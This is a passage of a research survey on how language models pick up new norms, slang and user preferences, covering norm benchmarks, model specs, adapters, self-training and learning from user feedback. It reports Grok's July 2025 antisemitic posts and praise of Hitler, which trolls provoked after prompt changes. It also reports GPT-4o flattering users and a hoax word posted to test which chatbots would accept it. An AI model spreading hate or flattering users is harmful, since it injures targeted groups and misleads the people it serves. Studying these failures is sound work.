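The results also suggest that learners could work out a norm and still fail to act on it. They scored highest in the New Zealand scenarios and lowest in the Chinese and Japanese ones, yet nearly all the learners wrote rules for China that were closer in meaning to the real norms than their rules for New Zealand. The measure of closeness is rough, however, and a rule could match the topic of a norm but miss the point. One rule for Japan was about letting the host set the pace, while the actual norm was that the host often opens with a short speech.

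In a smaller experiment with 15 scenarios, the researchers reversed some of the norms, so that one required respect for children instead of seniors and another required customers to be rude instead of polite. Reflective memory still raised Gemma 4 E4B's score, from −0.42 to −0.03. The procedure rewards agreement with whatever norm is on the checklist, whether or not the norm is good, which is what critics of following norms fear.

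People from the five cultures found 96 per cent of 100 sampled scenarios plausible and 90 per cent free of stereotyping. Human reviewers also accepted about 92 per cent of a sample of the judge's verdicts. But a simulated group leaves out most of what makes real norms difficult. Each character enforces a fixed list of norms for a whole country, which its compatriots never dispute and which does not change over the years. Real users also seldom score a conversation when it ends. The study is good evidence that small models can learn stable, unstated rules from clear feedback, but it did not test whether they can follow a norm that is changing or in dispute.

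### Moral change as a learning problem

Norms do change in ProgressGym, though over centuries. Qiu and colleagues collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022, including books, laws and newspapers, and sorted it by century. They further trained two sizes of Llama 3 for each of the nine centuries, producing 18 models to stand in for people of the past. To compare values, they asked a model 5,104 questions and reduced its answers to a list of 19 numbers, written φ, each covering one aspect of morality or outlook.

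In the basic task, PG-Follow, an AI system receives the preferences of each century's stand-in in turn and has to match them. Its score is

U = Σₙ ⟨φ(ŝₙ), φ(θₙ)⟩

Here ŝₙ is the stand-in for century n, θₙ is the AI system at that point, and the brackets measure how similar their lists of values are. A second task, PG-Predict, gives more credit for matching the values of later centuries, so a system scores higher if it anticipates change. In PG-Coevolve, the stand-ins also learn from the AI system's answers, to imitate how a chatbot might influence its users.

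Qiu and colleagues compared two strategies: retraining the model on each century's preferences as they arrive, and projecting the past trend forward to train on predicted preferences. Neither was reliably better. With a form of preference tuning that adjusts the weights directly, the first strategy scored slightly higher, 7.03 to 6.95 on PG-Follow and 31.7 to 31.3 on PG-Predict. With reinforcement learning, projection scored higher, 6.75 to 4.28 on PG-Follow and 29.5 to 23.3 on PG-Predict, but some runs damaged the model so badly that it couldn't follow instructions. The researchers call the results exploratory.

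The stand-ins are weak evidence about the past. The researchers found that they reflected historical trends in values only to a limited extent, and most of the texts are in English. Results from a system that learns in steps of a century are also of little use for designing one that must keep up with this year's slang.

PG-Predict's scoring measures progress by resemblance to later people. Although Qiu and colleagues say they make no prior assumption about the direction of moral progress, this scoring assumes that later values are better. That is a fair assumption about the abolition of slavery, but critics of following norms deny that it holds as a general rule.

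### Written principles

A developer can instead write down how its models should behave and have people revise the document. OpenAI does this with its Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version on 29 October 2026. The Spec's guidance is now based on five values: models should be faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, support people's ability to make their own choices, and act with care.

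In OpenAI's current Model Spec, care includes following relevant social and professional norms. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists a new default on social norms among the changes. The first draft, from May 2024, already included "Respect social norms and applicable law" (OpenAI, *Introducing the Model Spec*), but under the aim of reflecting well on the company. The current version connects norms with consideration for the people affected.

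OpenAI removed most of the detailed style guidance from its Model Spec because the right way to answer depends on a person's language, culture and preferences, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). The Spec gives the model less room to adapt its views on public questions. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, describes one of the Spec's examples, in which a user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision. The model should still give both sides, because the user's remark was not a request for slanted coverage.

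How far custom can change a model's behavior depends on the rank of the rule involved. Context alone can override a guideline, such as the one on swearing, but a user has to override a "user-level" principle explicitly. Users cannot override rules at the highest level. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) also ruled out local adaptations that override anything above a guideline, unless the law requires them.

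The Spec conflicts with the aim of PG-Predict, at least for a model acting on its own judgement. In a passage thezvi quotes, OpenAI warns that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides "what future society should choose". A model may raise considerations that could change a person's mind, but it should not treat its forecast of their eventual view as a decision they have already made.

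OpenAI decides on revisions to its Model Spec. Developers can direct their own applications, and users can direct their own conversations, but only within the limits OpenAI sets. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the document as open to public criticism and improvement, though the public has no vote. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the February 2025 version drew on outside feedback and lessons from alignment research. Revision can be quick, since the two latest versions appeared ten weeks apart.

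Anthropic also guides its Claude models with a document it calls a constitution. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* describes OpenAI's update as echoing that approach, but thezvi thinks the two documents have moved further apart. He says OpenAI's Spec consists of principles and rules of action, while the constitution emphasizes character and virtue. An approach based on character presumably leaves more to the model's judgement when it meets an unforeseen local custom. Anthropic has the final say over the constitution, as OpenAI does over the Spec.

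A written document lets outsiders see what changed and when, and object to it, which they cannot do when a norm enters the weights through millions of conversations. But a fixed text does not guarantee fixed or up-to-date behaviour. A model interprets words such as "relevant" and "respectful" using what it learned in training, so it can apply a new principle in an outdated way. It may also fail to follow the principle. In OpenAI's tests of compliance with the Spec, later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s, and the company acknowledges that its current models do not fully reflect the new version. Thezvi's main complaint is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they give little help with hard cases.

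### When groups disagree

Choosing which norms a model should follow is hard when two groups have incompatible norms. Telling the model to follow "relevant" norms does not settle which group's norms are relevant, and counting users favours whichever group is largest or uses the product most. Asking whom a norm affects is more useful.

People have the strongest claim to decide how others address them. Members of a group also have a strong claim to decide what outsiders call it, but they may disagree. Some Americans of Latin American descent call themselves "Latinx", while many others dislike the word. A model can use a more widely accepted term by default and still call an individual what that person prefers. Communities have a good claim to set the rules for conduct in their own spaces. A forum whose members use a reclaimed slur among themselves can reasonably expect moderators to allow it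 there, even if they would remove the same word from a message to a stranger.

The claim is much weaker when a norm restricts people who do not accept it. Suppose many employers in a country expect women to defer to male colleagues. A model advising a woman who works there should understand the expectation and explain what might happen if she ignores it, but it should not treat deference as her duty. A system that assigns one set of norms to each country can easily miss this kind of disagreement. People from the five cultures checked the scenarios for Liu and colleagues, and their few complaints about stereotyping were mainly about the roles given to Japanese women.

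Sometimes the developer has to choose between groups because no option is neutral. A moderation system, for example, must either leave a post up or take it down, and either decision enforces some group's norm. If the developer publishes the rule it used to choose, the group that lost can at least contest it.

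## Choosing where new usage is stored

After deciding that a model should learn a new usage, a developer has to choose whether to keep it in context, in stored memory, in an adapter or in the model's main weights.

| | Context | Stored memory | Adapter | Full weight update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When it takes effect | Within seconds | In the next conversation | After minutes or hours of training, plus testing | After weeks or months |
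| Whom it affects | One conversation, or everyone if it is in the developer's standing instructions | Usually one user | Anyone whose requests go through the adapter | Everyone who uses the model |
| How well it generalises | Well while the text is present, not at all without it | Well if the software retrieves the right note | Beyond the training examples, if they are varied | Potentially furthest |
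| What it may overwrite | No weights, though it can override trained behaviour in a reply | The same as context | Earlier lessons in the same adapter | Any skill or behaviour |
| How to remove it | Delete or block the text | Delete the notes | Detach or replace the adapter | Retrain, or restore an earlier checkpoint |

These differences matter most when something a model learned turns out to be false. Suppose hundreds of posts claim that teenagers say "plimsy" to mean pleasantly tired. Two months later, it emerges that members of an online forum invented the word and wrote the posts to see which chatbots would accept it as real.

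If the model learned "plimsy" through a web search, the model itself doesn't need repair. But the fake posts are still online and the next search may find them, so the developer has to block them or rely on the search results to also include articles about the hoax. If a chatbot saved a note that a user likes the word, deleting the note is enough, unless the software has also copied the word into another note, such as a summary of the user's writing style.

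An adapter trained on the posts might produce "plimsy" unprompted, and even "plimsiness". Detaching the adapter removes the word along with everything else it has learned. To keep the rest, the developer needs a copy saved before the hoax or has to retrain the adapter without the fake posts.

After a full weight update, the developer can't remove "plimsy" by deleting an entry. They can either restore an old checkpoint, which loses every improvement made since, or train the model on text explaining the hoax. The second option leaves the word in the model, which may be better, because a user who asks about "plimsy" needs to hear that it was a hoax.

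### Grok in July 2025

New usage is easiest to undo when it is stored in a model's context, but context can change far more than the model's vocabulary. Grok replies to people who tag it in posts on X, so it often has other people's posts in its context. *Asking Grok* (2026), a study of 169,137 such requests and replies, found that earlier content had triggered most of them. Grok's context also includes a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from its developer.

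On 4 July 2025, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". That weekend, the company changed Grok's published system prompt (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). The new instructions were to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated.

On 8 July, a troll account using the name Cindy Steinberg called children who had died in Texas floods "future fascists". Grok responded with an antisemitic meme about Jewish surnames. When a user asked which 20th-century figure could best deal with the problem, Grok named Hitler and later described how he would round people up and send them to camps. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a video-game character. According to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), neo-Nazi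 accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust, much as users had baited Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016.

Correcting Grok did not help for long. CBS News reported that it admitted several times to having misidentified the woman, then started writing about her again, sometimes in the same conversation. Admitting the mistake in a reply did not change Grok's weights, and it could still read the false posts.

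xAI published its explanation on 12 July, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) gives the details. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, the company had changed some code "upstream" of the bot. The change unexpectedly added a set of discontinued instructions to those Grok was following. They were live for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the bot. Staff then experimented with the instructions to find out which ones were responsible, and identified three:

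- Grok tells it like it is and is "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply.
- It should reply "just like a human", keep things engaging and not repeat what the post already says.

According to xAI, these lines made Grok put being engaging ahead of its core values and reinforce whatever leanings users had already brought out, including hate speech in the same thread. The instruction about tone is the most relevant here because it is also an easy way to make a chatbot pick up local slang and manners, but it applies to a group's hatreds as well as its harmless habits.

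xAI stressed that the faulty code was "independent of the underlying language model", as Ha (2025) reported in *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist & antisemitic posts*. If so, Grok took on the views and tone of the posts around it while its weights stayed the same.

### Doubts about the explanation

Some of the evidence fits xAI's account poorly. Daily Dot's *Grok went on racist rampage across X* (2025) mentions strange posts by Grok going back to 5 July, two days before the code change. Those posts could have come from xAI's deliberate changes to the published prompt that weekend. Engadget noted that some of the Nazi references appeared without prompting from users. According to Ha, the historian Angus Johnston called the claim that users had manipulated Grok "easily falsified".

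Musk also suggested that the faulty code was not the only cause. On the day of the apology, he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, 2025). Computer scientist Talia Ringer thought the update was probably an early release of Grok 4 and that a real fix would require retraining, according to Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*.

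The two explanations are compatible. Nothing in the three instructions mentions Jewish surnames or Hitler, so Grok must have got that material from its training data or from posts in its context. But Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* points out that a gradual worsening of the training data would not explain such a sudden change after one update. Most likely, the model had already learned antisemitic material, and new instructions and hostile threads led it to use that material. Outsiders can't confirm that the weights stayed the same, because their only evidence is xAI's statement.

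### The repair

xAI deleted posts, paused Grok's replies and said it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posted it. It removed the line about politically incorrect claims on 8 July, and later said it had also removed the old code and restructured the system. However, the revised prompt still encouraged such claims if they had empirical support, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. The new prompt also told Grok to ignore users' attempts to force a partisan answer to a political question.

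Removing the instructions did not remove what Grok had already posted. Grok 4, released on 9 July, had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found the viral "MechaHitler" meme. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes xAI's account of the problem and the line xAI added to the prompt, which told Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of past versions. A later prompt, printed in *Don't Change My View* (2025), instructs Grok to reject any "inappropriate or vulgar prior interactions" of its own that appear in search results. The fake posts about "plimsy" could also return through web search.

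### An adapter for each user

An adapter can learn a person's habits without changing the model for anyone else. But if it trains on everything a user writes, it may learn passing moods and topics along with lasting changes. *SPRInG* (Kim and Kim, 2026) describes a system that trains on only part of each user's new text and keeps some of it to retrieve later. The base model, Google's small Gemma 3 4B, stayed frozen, and each user had their own LoRA adapter.

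**Scoring.** When a new batch of a user's text arrives, the system scores each item by

S = −log(p_adapted / p_base) + α log p_base

Here p_base is the probability that the plain model gives the text, and p_adapted is the probability with the user's current adapter attached. Both logarithms are averaged per token so that long texts are not at a disadvantage. The first term measures novelty and is high when the adapter makes the user's words less likely than the plain model does, which suggests that the user has moved away from what the adapter learned. The second term is meant to filter out gibberish, and Kim and Kim gave it a weight, α, of 1.

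**Updating.** The system trains the adapter on the 30 per cent of items with the highest scores and ignores the rest.

**Storing.** The system then rescores those items with the updated adapter, along with the items already in a replay store. It keeps the 50 with the highest scores in the store, since these are the examples the adapter still hasn't absorbed well. It never trains on them again and uses them only as context.

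To answer a new request, the system searches the store for the two most relevant items and discards any that fall below a threshold. If any remain, it calculates the probability of each possible next token with and without them in context, then averages the two. For example, if "plimsy" has a probability of 2 per cent from the adapter alone and 40 per cent with an old post in context, the average is 21 per cent.

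Kim and Kim tested this on scientific abstracts and Amazon reviews, with 100 authors for each. They split each author's writing into five consecutive periods, and after each update had the model write its own versions of texts the author wrote in that period. They compared the two versions using ROUGE-1, which measures how many words they share, and ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words they share in the same order. The table gives averages over the last four periods. CAMA is an earlier method that trains on the new text a model is most confident about, mixed with older examples.

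| Method | Abstracts: ROUGE-1 / ROUGE-L | Reviews: ROUGE-1 / ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 0.301 / 0.147 | 0.302 / 0.125 |
| Retrieval from the current period | 0.301 / 0.159 | 0.276 / 0.123 |
| Adapter trained on the current period | 0.319 / 0.153 | 0.307 / 0.125 |
| Adapter trained on all periods so far | 0.300 / 0.146 | 0.309 / 0.123 |
| CAMA | 0.337 / 0.164 | 0.312 / 0.125 |
| SPRInG's adapter without retrieval | 0.324 / 0.155 | 0.313 / 0.125 |
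| Full SPRInG | 0.350 / 0.190 | 0.326 / 0.142 |

SPRInG did best on both tasks, but mostly because it combined an adapter with retrieval. Without retrieval, its adapter did worse than CAMA on abstracts and about the same on reviews. Selecting the training data carefully helped less. On abstracts, training on the top 30 per cent gave a ROUGE-1 score of 0.324, against 0.312 for a random 30 per cent and 0.300 for all the data. On reviews, careful selection beat random selection by only 0.001.

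Training the adapter on all the abstracts to date made it worse over time. Its ROUGE-1 score fell from 0.319 in the first update period to 0.282 in the last, below the plain model's 0.298. Old reviews were often about unrelated products, and adding retrieved ones to the context also made the plain model worse. SPRInG's threshold avoided much of this by using retrieved reviews for only 41 per cent of requests.

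The scoring may be badly suited to new slang. Suppose a review in familiar words has an average log-probability of −2.5 from the plain model and −2.8 with the adapter. Its novelty is the difference, 0.3, and its score is 0.3 − 2.5, or −2.2. A review full of unknown slang might get −4.0 from both, because neither was trained on those words. Its novelty is then zero and its score is −4.0, so the system would choose the familiar review first. It would make the same choice without the second term, because the scores would be 0.3 and 0. In the experiment, the text that was hardest for the adapted model to predict did tend to score lower. Kim and Kim want this because hard text may be noise, but new words can also be hard to predict until the model learns them.

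They also tested a sudden, temporary change by replacing two periods of an author's abstracts with another person's and then switching back. In the final period, SPRInG's ROUGE-1 score was 0.346, compared with 0.349 without the swap. The small difference is encouraging for recovery from a hoax, but ROUGE-1 measures word overlap across the whole abstract, so it could hardly show whether the adapter still held one unwanted word.

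Each adapter takes about 12 megabytes, or half that at lower numerical precision, and the replay store adds 0.3 megabytes. For 100 million users, the 12-megabyte adapters would need about 1.2 petabytes. Kim and Kim assume a service would keep only each user's latest adapter, which saves space but leaves no earlier copy to restore after a hoax. They recommend letting users reset or edit their preferences.

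### A model that writes its own lessons

Putting a fact into the weights takes more than showing the model a text once. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite new information as training material for itself. They tested this method, SEAL, with Qwen2.5-7B on short encyclopaedia passages. The model read a passage, listed its implications and trained on both. It then had to answer questions without the passage in its context.

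The researchers used reinforcement learning to teach the model to write more useful lists. In each of two rounds, it wrote five lists for each of 50 passages. They trained a separate copy of the model on each list, three times over, and measured how well the copies answered questions. The model then trained on the best list for each passage, so that it would write more like that in future. This table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly on new passages, when the model learned either one passage or 200 together:

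| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's own list, before reinforcement learning | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and a list by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and the model's own list, after reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone barely helped, which suggests that a developer can't teach a model "plimsy" by adding one definition to the training data. The word needs to appear in many different statements. Even with the best method, the model answered fewer than half the questions correctly, although Zweiger and colleagues had chosen passages it could understand when given them in its context. Putting a fact in the context is therefore likely to work better than training if the software can reliably retrieve that fact.

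The team also updated the model on eight passages in sequence, retesting it on the earlier ones after each update. Its accuracy on the earlier passages declined gradually but did not collapse. SEAL had no protection against forgetting, so a system that mixed in old material might do better. The test covered only questions about the passages, so it doesn't show whether the updates also weakened the model's manners or refusals. Zweiger and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and full retraining could produce more or less forgetting.

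Each trial update took 30 to 45 seconds, and a round of 750 took about six hours on two high-end processors. The method also needs questions with known answers for every passage, and slang posts do not come with them. The researchers suggest that the model could write them itself. That would be risky with a hoax, because a model could turn one fake definition of "plimsy" into a dozen confident examples and then reward itself for remembering them.

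### When each route is better

A new word should normally be stored first in the model's context, as retrieved text, because many new words soon disappear, some are fakes, and retrieved text is easy to replace. The software should treat that text as evidence of how people speak, and should not add an instruction to copy their tone, like the one Grok was given. Usage specific to one person, such as a preferred form of address, is better stored in memory.

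An adapter suits a group with a stable vocabulary of its own, such as players of a particular game, because other users never receive it. Keeping dated copies of the adapter makes mistakes much easier to undo. Full weight updates are best for usage that has lasted and many people need. They also help with old words that have new meanings. Nothing prompts a model that misreads "slop" as pig feed to search for a definition, so the new meaning has to be in its weights, or the software has to search without a request from the model.

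The evidence for these choices is indirect. Kim and Kim measured how closely a model could match a person's writing, while Zweiger and colleagues measured memory for facts. Neither team compared all four routes, taught a model new slang or tried to remove an individual lesson. To test the choices directly, researchers could teach a model the same new words by each route, then declare some of the words hoaxes and remove those. They could then check whether the model still used the hoax words, whether it remembered the real ones, and whether its other behaviour had changed.

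## Turning users' reactions into lessons

To train a model on live conversations, a developer has to work out which answers were good and which need correcting. Millions of answers are too many to check by hand, so the developer relies mainly on how users reacted. Most users aren't trying to mislead the model, but even honest reactions are scarce, come from an unrepresentative group and are easy to misread.

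### Ratings and reactions

**Explicit feedback** is a deliberate judgement, such as a click on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. **Implicit feedback** is evidence from what the user does next, such as correcting the model, rephrasing the request, saying thanks or saying nothing.

Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, counted ratings and reactions expressed in messages over nine weeks of chats between 372 Google software developers and a coding assistant. The developers rated about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6 per cent. A language model that labelled their messages found frustration in about 7 per cent of turns and satisfaction in 1 per cent. Its labels matched human labels 75 per cent of the time on a sample. Complaints probably outnumber thanks because a dissatisfied user still needs something fixed.

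Feedback looks much more common if every request for a change counts. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 public chatbot conversations by hand. They counted a message as negative feedback if the user rephrased a request, pointed out a mistake, explained how to fix it or asked for something missing. This included neutral requests such as "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" By this definition, more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, and praise was rare.

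When a user doesn't reply, the answer could have been perfect or the user could have given up. About a third of the Google conversations consisted of a single request, so they contained no reaction to the answer. Clicks can be ambiguous too. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) describes a public tool that comments on research papers. Users voted on 2.5 per cent of its 27,587 comments and marked 4.9 per cent as resolved. They resolved 41 per cent of the comments they had voted down, compared with 24 per cent of those they had voted up, which suggests that some people clicked "resolve" to dismiss advice they disagreed with.

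A user may also like a plausible wrong answer or be annoyed by a right one, as Nam and colleagues point out. Thumbs-up data probably contributed to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattering users in 2025.

### Who is missing

People who rate answers are not a random sample of users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, warns that people may be more likely to click thumbs up or thumbs down after a notably good or bad answer. This can badly distort the average rating. Suppose 800 of 1,000 answers satisfy their users, and 1 per cent of satisfied users leave a rating, against 5 per cent of dissatisfied ones. The developer receives 8 thumbs up and 10 thumbs down, which suggests 44 per cent approval when the true figure is 80 per cent.

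*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) simulated this problem and found that the plain average missed the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. A statistical correction reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points, but it needed prior estimates of how often satisfied users click and how much more often dissatisfied ones do. A developer would have to get those estimates separately, such as by surveying a random sample of users.

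Other people are missing from the data altogether. Those who try a chatbot once and leave give no further reactions, and Nam and colleagues excluded anyone who had made ten requests or fewer. For learning language and norms, the most important missing people may be those a conversation is about. If a user asks for a joke about a minority and laughs at it, the log records the user's reaction but no reaction from members of that minority.

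### What a reaction can teach

Some user reactions show only whether an answer was good, while others also show how to change it. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains a personal AI agent on both kinds while people use it. After each user reply, a second model scores the agent's previous action as +1, −1 or 0, and if the reply contains a usable correction, it also writes a short hint. For example, "Thanks, looks good" produces only a score, while "you should have checked the file first" produces a score and a hint. In tests with simulated users, the agent learned their preferences in about ten sessions.

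Corrections help models improve their answers. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had two models revise answers from real conversations, with and without the user's feedback. With feedback, the larger model fixed the problem in 89 per cent of cases, up from 70 without it, and the smaller model in 53 per cent, up from 26. An AI judge assessed whether each problem was fixed, and human checkers agreed with it only weakly on these conversations. Feedback also helped on a second set of conversations, in which the researchers had planted the errors, and there the checkers agreed closely with the AI judge.

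The researchers also looked at cases in which only the revision made with feedback fixed the problem. An AI judge that had not seen the feedback chose the corrected revision as the better one in only 34 per cent of the larger model's cases and 54 per cent of the smaller one's. A developer that uses such a judge to check its training data could therefore discard the corrections that the model most needed.

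Other corrections apply only to the person who makes them. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the model should not learn to give everyone vegan pasta recipes. In the same study, another model classified only 47.9 per cent of the feedback as applicable to every user with the same question.

### Learning from the next message

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train a model on the user's next message without first turning that message into a score. A model can often identify what was wrong with its answer once it has read the user's reply. The method, called self-distillation, uses this ability by training the model to answer from the start as it would have if that reply had been in its context.

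Each lesson has three parts: the conversation so far, x, the model's answer, y, and the user's next message, o. The software runs the answer through the model twice, once normally and once with the next message added to the context. The second run shows how probable the model would have found each token in hindsight. The signal for token i is

Aᵢ = log [ p(yᵢ | x, o, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) / p(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) ]

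Suppose a model drafts a work email beginning "Hey", and the user asks for a more formal tone. If the probability of "Hey" was 20 per cent at first and 2 per cent in hindsight, its signal is log 0.1, or about −2.3, and training makes "Hey" less likely in similar emails. Tokens that are more probable in hindsight have a positive signal, and training makes them more likely.

Over a whole answer, the method minimizes

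L = Σᵢ KL( p(· | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) ‖ p(· | x, o, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) )

KL measures how far one set of next-token probabilities is from another, and is zero when they match. The hindsight probabilities stay fixed during each update, so training moves the ordinary predictions towards them. If the user's next message has nothing to do with the answer, such as an arithmetic question after the model has written an email, the two sets are nearly the same and the model learns almost nothing.

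The team first tested the method on logs from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between real users and older GPT models. They trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 conversations selected because they contained feedback, and trained another copy on 14,000 chosen at random. Higher scores are better:

| Test | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
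| Exact instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Hard maths and coding (ArenaHard-v2) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard-v2) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small, but the model got them from ordinary conversations, without ratings or ideal answers. Fine-tuning the smaller Qwen3-4B to copy the logged answers lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, while self-distillation raised it to 46.1.

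When Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) later applied the method to 15,000 other WildChat examples in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Qwen3-8B's scores fell by about two to three points on general requests, exact instructions and knowledge. They trained only an adapter and used different data, which may partly explain why their results differed from the earlier ones. The method's benefit seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

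### Simulated users who change their minds

Buening and colleagues also tested whether a model could follow a user whose preferences change. Qwen3-4B summarized online posts for a simulated user, played by Qwen3-8B, who wanted short, casual and beginner-friendly answers. A judge preferred the trained model's style to the original model's more than 85 per cent of the time after 50 interactions, rising to more than 95 per cent after 200.

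In another run, the user's preference reversed after 250 interactions, for example from concise and casual to detailed and professional. The model soon reversed what it had learned. Of these experiments, this one most closely resembles a changing norm, and it shows that a model can drop a style it learned earlier.

The third test introduced three compatible preferences one after another: no emojis, no filler praise, and direct answers with little formatting. Each phase lasted 500 interactions, and Qwen3-8B learned each new preference while keeping the earlier ones. This time Claude Haiku 4.5 simulated the user and judged the results, because smaller models were too unreliable.

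These users gave more consistent feedback than real users usually do, because they were instructed to comment only on how well each answer fitted their preferences. The judges assessed style, not accuracy. A model that can reverse its style so quickly would also be easy to steer, and Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish honest from hostile feedback.

### Nightly training over 127 simulated lives

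Small errors can build up when a model keeps learning from its own work. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied this with Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights, small enough to run on a phone or laptop. In each simulated "life", the model attempted 30 tasks a day, and a simulated user reacted to each result. A judge selected the attempts worth learning from, and the model's adapter trained on them overnight, along with other recent lessons. The study ran 127 lives, lasting from 14 days to a year.

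Most of the experiments took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The model received a request, such as one for men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, then had to search for a product and buy it. Its test score, from 0 to 100, measured how well its purchases matched 50 requests it never trained on. Before training, it scored about 13.

The first experiment compared five arrangements, with five lives each:

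| Who chose the lessons | Average exam score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| The shop's own scoring, which knows the true outcome | 63.2 |
| The user's stated verdict, read without error | 41.6 |
| The model, reviewing its own attempt | 27.0 |
| The model, reviewing its attempt and the user's words | 23.1 |
| Nobody, so no training | 14.2 |

When trained on true outcomes, the model reached 62 within a week and stayed there. When it judged itself without the user's words, it reached 55 by day 7, then lost about half of that in the second week. (These averages cover four lives because a fifth crashed early.) When it judged itself with the user's words, in a separate set of five year-long lives, it peaked at 52, fell back to its starting level by day 14 and ended the year at 5, with three of the five lives at zero. The one year-long life trained on true outcomes ended at 61. None of the four adapter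 designs tried, including some that froze older lessons, prevented the decline.

The model had to learn a simple skill, completing a purchase. It did so in 19 per cent of exam tasks at first, and in 99 per cent after 14 days of training on true outcomes. The quality of what it bought hardly changed. In a life that "collapsed", the model had learned to stop buying.

### Telling approval from politeness

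Kongsilp built a reaction reader as an alternative judge. This separate small model classified the user's response based on the request, the user's words and what the user did next, without access to the attempt itself. Its weights stayed fixed throughout each life, so the learning model could not alter its own judge. An attempt became a lesson if the reader classified the reaction as approval, while unclear reactions taught the model nothing.

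There were three versions. The first learned from satisfaction labels in one collection of chats. The second learned from reactions labelled by a larger model, including polite complaints and sarcasm. The third asked two questions: whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result, and only then what the verdict was. The table shows how they treated some typical reactions:

| Reaction | First version | Second version | Third version |
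|---|---|---|---|
| "Perfect, exactly what I needed" | Approval | Approval | Approval |
| Next request, with no comment | Sometimes approval | Mostly unclear | Unclear |
| "I guess that'll do" | Approval | Unclear | Unclear |
| Warm thanks for trying, then leaving | Approval | Often approval | Unclear |
| "I said size 9" | Disapproval | Disapproval | Disapproval |

The first version worked fairly well with simulated users who gave plain verdicts. Four of its five lives scored between 34 and 59 on day 14, although none learned from more than seven attempts.

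For the second version, Kongsilp made the users more realistic. Some thanked the model after a failure, while others gave vague replies or moved on without comment. Two lives reached 55 and 57, but the other three fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night. In each of those three, the reader had mistaken between one and three polite give-ups for successes. In one case, the model failed to buy any loafers, and the user thanked it warmly for trying and said they would leave it for now. The reader gave this the top score with 92 per cent confidence.

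The third version was much better at recognizing give-ups and polite complaints. On recorded responses, it misclassified 1.0 per cent of them as successes, compared with 15.8 per cent for the second version. But it also missed more real approval, counting 59 per cent of plain acceptances as successes, down from 70 per cent. Four of its five lives scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 scored by lives trained on true outcomes. The fifth collapsed after learning from one give-up on the first night.

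The four good lives then fell to between 36 and 44 by day 30 and between 9 and 22 by day 60, no better than the lives in which the model judged itself. Yet at most 10 per cent of their lessons were failures. A shortage of lessons may be the cause, since they learned from only about two attempts a day, compared with 20 or 21 in the lives judged by the true outcome. But lives in the earlier experiment had kept their gains for two weeks on even fewer. Kongsilp does not settle on a cause and suggests testing this one by limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day.

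### When the user cannot see the result

WebShop's users always knew whether a purchase was right. In a second setting, τ²-bench, the model worked in customer service, with another model playing the customers. The customers could not see the company's database, and they often thanked the model for bookings or refunds it had got wrong. The third reader correctly recognized their thanks as sincere, but 80 per cent of the conversations it accepted were failures. After 30 days, the larger model's success rate had fallen from 23 to 4 per cent.

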